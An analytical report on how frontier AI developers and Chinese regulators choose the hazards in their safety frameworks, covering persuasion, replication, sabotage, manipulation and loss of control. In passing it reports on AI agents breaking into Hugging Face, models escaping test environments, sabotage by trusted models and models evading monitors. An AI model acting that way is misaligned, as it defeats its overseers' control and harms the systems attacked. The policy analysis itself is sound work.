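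By Maier's account, Moonshot published results for only one severe hazard, cyber offence. The lack of a published result for biological weapons is much harder to interpret. The company may have tested K3.1 Pro's knowledge of them and found little, found something and kept it private, or never run the test. Developers can have good reasons for secrecy, because a detailed account of where a model helps with a pathogen could help an attacker. They could still say that they had run the test and whether the result changed the release.

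More companies were saying at least that much by December 2025. The Future of Life Institute credited Z.ai and xAI with sharing more about how they assess risks. Z.ai is unusual in disclosing tests without having a framework to compare them with. The institute's reviewers found that companies paid too little attention to key categories of risk and did not adequately check whether their test results hold outside the test. They also doubted that the companies' external reviewers were independent.

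## Why hazards are added and dropped

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added nearly the same hazard under the name harmful manipulation. Both companies could read the same research and test the same models, so evidence about the danger cannot fully explain why they made opposite decisions.

Developers seldom fully explain why their lists change. The table separates the reasons they have given from causes inferred only from timing or context.

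| Change | Date | Reason given | Possible cause, not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic replaces its replication threshold with one for AI research | October 2024 | AI development could outpace the company's ability to handle new risks | Replication alone says little about how much harm a model can do |
| OpenAI drops persuasion | April 2025 | Outside its definition of severe harm | The harm seemed reversible |
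| TC260 says more about weapons and loss of control | September 2025 | Extremists could get knowledge of weapons from AI | Open-weight and reasoning models had spread |
| Google DeepMind adds manipulation | September 2025 | Early research pointed to possible severe harm | The EU code had listed it in July |
| Anthropic adds sabotage and drops nuclear, radiological and cyber risks | February 2026 | None for the removals | Its compliance document already covered them |
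| Meta adds loss of control | By June 2026 | Many disasters become possible if testing or monitoring fails | EU and Californian rules both name it |

### Persuasion at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework, the December 2023 beta. A model reached the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that ran against their natural interest. Version 2 removed the hazard and did not list it even as a Research Category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would handle persuasion through its other policies.

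AI safety experts disagreed about version 2 of OpenAI's framework. According to Fortune (2025), some praised its stronger emphasis on emerging threats such as autonomous replication. But version 2 had moved replication from a tracked category, model autonomy, down to the hazards under study. Replication therefore appears as an addition in the headings, even though OpenAI had to do less about it than before.

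Google DeepMind added its manipulation level in version 3.0 of its framework, on 22 September 2025. It said early research had identified manipulation as one of the areas where severe risks were most likely to arise, but called that research "nascent". OpenAI had moved replication off its main list because of a similar concern that the threat models were not mature enough.

The two companies' practices differ less than their lists of hazards. OpenAI still studies how persuasive its models are, including their effects on emotional well-being, and Google DeepMind asks for only light security measures against manipulation risks. They differ mainly at release. Under version 3.0 of Google's framework, a model that reached the manipulation level would need a safety case, a written argument that safeguards had reduced the risk enough, accepted by reviewers before outside deployment. OpenAI's framework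 requires nothing similar for persuasion.

Google DeepMind has also strengthened its treatment of misalignment. Version 3.0 of its framework described the misalignment levels as illustrative and set no criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1, seven months later, placed misalignment in the lower of the framework's two regular tiers. The company could strengthen its treatment of manipulation in the same way, or drop it as OpenAI did.

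### From replication to sabotage at Anthropic

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, treated autonomous replication as a reason for stronger safeguards. Version 2.0, which Anthropic's changelog dates to 15 October 2024, made it a checkpoint that called for further evaluation but did not automatically trigger new safeguards. The same version added a threshold for AI research, because Anthropic worried that a model able to do such research could speed up development so much that the company could not deal with the risks in time.

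By version 2.2, Anthropic's RSP had two research thresholds. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, kept only the higher threshold and reworded it. Anthropic also dropped its promise that, when a model reached the lower threshold, it would produce an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

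Anthropic therefore kept the hazard but gave up its earlier warning. It did so in the same month that it had difficulty ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower threshold. A sceptic could say the company changed the threshold because its models had nearly reached it. Anthropic says that preset levels proved far more ambiguous than it expected, and that the science of evaluation could not settle whether a model had passed them. Both accounts could be true, since an ambiguous threshold becomes a practical problem only when a model gets close to it.

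Version 3.0 also added sabotage, continuing the move away from replication. The 2023 policy addressed the risk of a model that could survive outside the company, whereas sabotage is most dangerous when a model stays inside the company and people trust it with important work.

Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks at the same time, along with its references to cyber operations, which it had only been assessing. It gave no explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may now consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Alternatively, its compliance framework, published two months earlier, may have made the entries unnecessary. The second explanation fits cyber offence better, since Anthropic still tests for it and restricts access to Claude Mythos 5.2 partly because of it.

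Anthropic's public reasons for version 3.0 mostly concern why it stopped promising to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They include the ambiguous thresholds, a political climate opposed to regulation, and safeguards that no company could put in place alone. These reasons do not explain why Anthropic removed nuclear weapons from the list of hazards and added sabotage. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, likewise expected the controversy to be about the move away from hard commitments.

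### Loss of control at Meta

Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, covered chemical and biological weapons and cyber offence. Meta added loss of control in the second version, arguing that a developer who can no longer evaluate or monitor a model is exposed to many disasters at once. This is a good reason to include the hazard, but it applied equally in February 2025.

Legal requirements may explain the timing. The EU published its code of practice in July 2025 and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and both name loss of control. More capable agents could also explain it, since Meta would have had little reason to worry about a model evading its monitors before models could carry out long tasks alone.

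Meta's rule for selecting hazards excludes harms that people can partly repair. Loss of control also easily meets this rule because Meta defines it as irreversible.

### China's official framework

TC260 published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. Sheehan and Singer identify three main changes.

- *Open-weight models*: version 2.0 has the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. TC260 warns that flaws in a base model can spread to products built on it, and that criminals can more easily train malicious models. Its proposed remedy is little more than better assessment of how flaws spread.
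- *Social effects*: version 1.0 had a brief and ambiguous reference to employment. Version 2.0 describes falling demand for traditional labour and warns that reliance on AI could weaken people's ability to learn and create independently.
- *Catastrophic risks*: version 2.0 goes into more depth on weapons and loss of control, and it puts human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI.

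Sheehan and Singer connect the changes to a year of technical advances, especially the spread of open-weight models and the arrival of models that reason step by step. Their interpretation is plausible because Chinese developers had released many of the open models.

These additions are better evidence of Chinese priorities if the framework was written mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 said version 1.0 was meant to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and it issued both versions with official English translations, so the framework could be mostly diplomacy. Sheehan and Singer, however, think the main audience is domestic. TC260 released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations the following week, and version 1.0 had led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0, so at least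 some Chinese companies know these hazards well even if they have no policies of their own.

### OpenAI's five tests

A hazard can drop off a list because the developer has changed its mind about the danger or because it has changed the rule for choosing hazards. OpenAI introduced an explicit rule in the same version that removed persuasion. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk passes all five of these tests:

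- *Plausible*: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- *Net new*: people could not bring about the same outcome without frontier AI, at the same scale and cost and with the same skills, using tools such as those available in 2021.
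- *Immediate or irreversible*: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

The next table applies these tests to three hazards. OpenAI has decided that biological weapons qualify and persuasion does not, but it has not published whether each hazard meets each test, so the entries for individual tests are inferences from the wording.

| Test | Biological weapons | Persuasion | Social disorder |
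|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Measurable | Pass, with difficulty | Partly | Mostly fail |
| Severe | Pass | Disputed | Usually fail |
| Net new | Pass | Disputed | Usually fail |
| Immediate or irreversible | Pass | Disputed | Pass if immediate |

#### Biological weapons

A model that guides a novice through making a known pathogen offers help that the tools of 2021 did not, and an outbreak could kill thousands before anyone contained it. The only difficulty is measuring the risk. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests the company can run, so those tests no longer show that the risk is low, but they do not show that it is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

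#### Persuasion

Researchers can measure how far a conversation shifts someone's opinion, but many steps separate that shift from thousands of deaths. Propaganda is also old, which counts against treating AI persuasion as a "net new" risk. But the "net new" test considers cost, and a personal conversation with each of ten million voters would have been unaffordable in 2021.

OpenAI said it excluded persuasion because of its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought the only technical ground for exclusion was the last test, which Meta had proposed first. He accepted that a company can reasonably leave out harms that society can deal with after they start. But people influenced by a very persuasive model might not want to undo its effects, and the model might convince them that it was not persuasive.

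This objection is strong for a model at the old Critical level but much weaker for the influence campaigns OpenAI investigates today, which outsiders can expose and counter. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a framework should track a hazard before it becomes irreversible. OpenAI has Research Categories for capabilities that fail the five tests but could still contribute to severe harm. The tests explain why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, but not why it didn't make persuasion a Research Category.

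#### Social disorder

If a chatbot spread a false story about a crime and a riot followed, the harm would be immediate and the causal path easy to describe. But a riot that killed 60 people would fall far below OpenAI's severity threshold, and rumours started riots long before 2021. Testing the model would also reveal little about the risk, which depends on how tense the city already was.

OpenAI could therefore leave social disorder out of its framework without taking any position on free speech. China's content rules set no minimum number of casualties, so its regulators could include social disorder without believing that it is as dangerous as a pandemic. Much of the difference between the two lists would then come from the rules for selecting hazards, even if it looked like a difference in political values.

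The rule still reflects a judgement about which harms matter most, because it counts only mass casualties and very large losses. A government that puts public order first would choose differently. Whether a hazard is covered also depends on where a developer sets the threshold. A false story that caused a $300 billion banking crisis would pass the severity test, and OpenAI would then have to decide whether AI had made the crisis possible in a new way.

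### Six explanations

#### A shared view of the threat

Developers and governments may list the same hazards because they see the same dangers. The best evidence for this is cyber offence in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and within months TC260 had described models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. OpenAI named the break-in and Astra's cyber ability as the two developments that showed the growing risk, and announced that its framework would change. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's new monitoring had not covered the model involved in the break-in because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

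A shared view of the threat explains the agreement on biological weapons much better than it explains changes to the rest of the lists. Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations only about six months before OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet its Critical threshold for cyber offence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made opposite decisions about persuasion within half a year.

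#### Shared advisers and commitments

Frameworks also resemble each other because the same people help write them and companies read each other's. METR and SaferAI advised G42. OpenAI says Meta's framework informed its five tests, and Google DeepMind cites METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum as part of the discussion behind its own framework. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, as it had hoped.

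METR (2025) made copying even easier by publishing a template framework, with example wording and blanks to fill in, that any company may use freely. METR based it mainly on the EU code and, to a lesser extent, on existing company policies. A developer in Abu Dhabi or Seoul that started from this template could end up with European hazard categories even if European law doesn't apply to it.

However, advice and commitments alone do not determine which hazards a framework covers. METR has long been concerned about autonomous replication, yet G42's framework has no entry for it. Naver signed the same Seoul commitments as OpenAI and Anthropic, then published a second framework that names none of the frontier hazards.

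#### Law

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is the clearest documented case. It dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework in April 2025, then included harmful manipulation in its compliance document of 28 May 2026. OpenAI says this document explains how its practices align with legal requirements, and the EU code requires developers to assess manipulation. OpenAI still called its approach to the hazard exploratory and preferred to watch for misuse after release, so the law seems to have changed the company's documentation more than its views.

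The law may also have influenced Google DeepMind. Version 3.0 of its framework appeared about two months after the EU code and used the code's term "systemic risk" in its review rules. This evidence is circumstantial, and Google DeepMind said it added manipulation as a result of research.

Voluntary policies have also influenced laws. Anthropic published its policy before any of these laws existed, and it says the principles behind such policies helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code. A company may still drop a hazard from its voluntary policy after a law covers it. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 with nuclear weapons and some cyberattacks on its list, and the next month Anthropic removed both subjects from its own policy. A legal requirement may make such removals easier, since the company still has to cover the hazard in another document.

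#### Whether a hazard can be measured

OpenAI formally requires that a hazard be measurable before tracking it, which helps to explain why version 2 of its framework moved nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and autonomous replication to its list of hazards under study.

Measurability matters a great deal to OpenAI, but other developers have kept or added hazards that they admit they cannot measure well. Google DeepMind set a threshold for manipulation while calling the research nascent. Anthropic has kept a threshold for AI research automation through several rewrites, although it admits the threshold is hard to apply.

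When a threshold is hard to measure, a company can also more easily avoid declaring that a model has crossed it. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason to avoid this, because the declaration could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause.

#### The developer's business

Companies tend to list hazards their own products could cause. Naver and Samsung sell consumer services and devices, and their current frameworks mostly concern bad outputs. Meta includes large-scale fraud, much of which takes place on networks like its own. Only American frameworks set a threshold for automating AI research, and most of the companies with such a threshold use AI to build their next models.

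OpenAI is the main exception. It dropped persuasion from its framework, even though it runs one of the most popular consumer chatbots in the world and so has more opportunity than almost any other company to change what people believe. Its business could also explain that decision, since a persuasion threshold might have delayed its main product, but no public evidence confirms this motive. Because business interests can explain either adding or dropping a hazard after the fact, they are a weak explanation unless someone can predict which decision they will lead to.

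#### Political control of speech

China's binding rules begin with content that could threaten the state, and no American framework has a similar entry. These entries were clearly added for political reasons, because the rules themselves mention state power, national unity and socialist values.

Political censorship is a poor explanation for the rest of the Chinese pattern. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator, guided the TC260 framework, which covers biological weapons and loss of control in increasing detail. The Shanghai framework leaves out forbidden content. The Emirates also punish false rumours online, but the Emirati company G42 set its thresholds for biological weapons and cyber offence. South Korea is a democracy without China's political censorship, yet its companies' frameworks focus most on content.

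Politics affects American policies as well, though less through speech. Anthropic said it was promising less on its own partly because governments had begun to put competitiveness and economic growth ahead of safety. No one has shown that this political shift also changed the company's choice of hazards.

### Two readings of the Chinese pattern

DeepSeek and Alibaba have published no frontier frameworks, but both helped draft China's detailed standard on content. One explanation is that the state already tells companies what to test for, so they have less reason to write their own lists. The other is that companies give political priorities the attention and staff they would otherwise give to catastrophic hazards.

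#### The state has already written the list

Several analysts support the first reading, although none argues for it in quite this form. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers attributed Chinese companies' grades largely to their regulatory environment. Companies have a reason to wait for official guidance if regulators treat TC260's framework as a benchmark, as the legal scholar Wen Yuheng suggests, or quickly turn it into binding standards, as Sheehan and Singer expect.

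The Chinese content standard may make company frameworks seem unnecessary because it supplies the risks, the number of test questions and the pass mark. However, a company relying on that standard would have no list of frontier hazards. American companies kept their voluntary policies after SB 53 took effect, but that law tells large developers to write their own thresholds, so it could lead companies to produce frameworks rather than abandon them.

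#### Political priorities crowd out catastrophic hazards

Some of the best evidence for the second reading comes from Chinese institutions. The state research institute CAICT found that Chinese tests focus more on legal and political compliance than foreign ones do, and it left CBRN weapons out of its own report on AI safety. Sheehan and Singer expect political content to remain the main concern of China's binding rules. These observations show that content takes priority, but not that work on content has displaced work on weapons.

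Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology whom Sheehan and Singer quote, considers the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates in version 2.0, because it brought AI-developed weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI into policy discussions. This partly counters the idea that political priorities are steadily crowding out these subjects. TC260 said more about them in 2025 and became more specific in 2026, while the new content standard was coming into force. If they were being crowded out, we would expect official texts to have said less about them over time.

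Censorship work could still crowd out other safety work inside companies, where the same staff may have to get models through the content tests before doing anything else. No company has published figures on how these teams spend their time, which would help to settle the question. The pursuit of economic growth may also draw more attention away from AI risks than censorship does. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing currently gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, both in rhetoric and in practice.

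#### Evidence that fits neither reading well

Mistral, a French company that does not have to follow Chinese content rules, also had no framework in July 2026. A company can therefore lack a framework for reasons unrelated to China, such as a small staff or models that trail the best ones.

Z.ai and Moonshot are harder to explain on either reading. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3, and Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, although the content standard required neither step. Companies waiting for the state would not have acted, and companies with no attention to spare would probably not have noticed the problem. Z.ai and Moonshot both acted after their models had become good at finding and exploiting security flaws. If that was the reason, other Chinese developers may start to address biological weapons when their models become clearly useful to someone trying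 to make one, whatever the content rules require by then.
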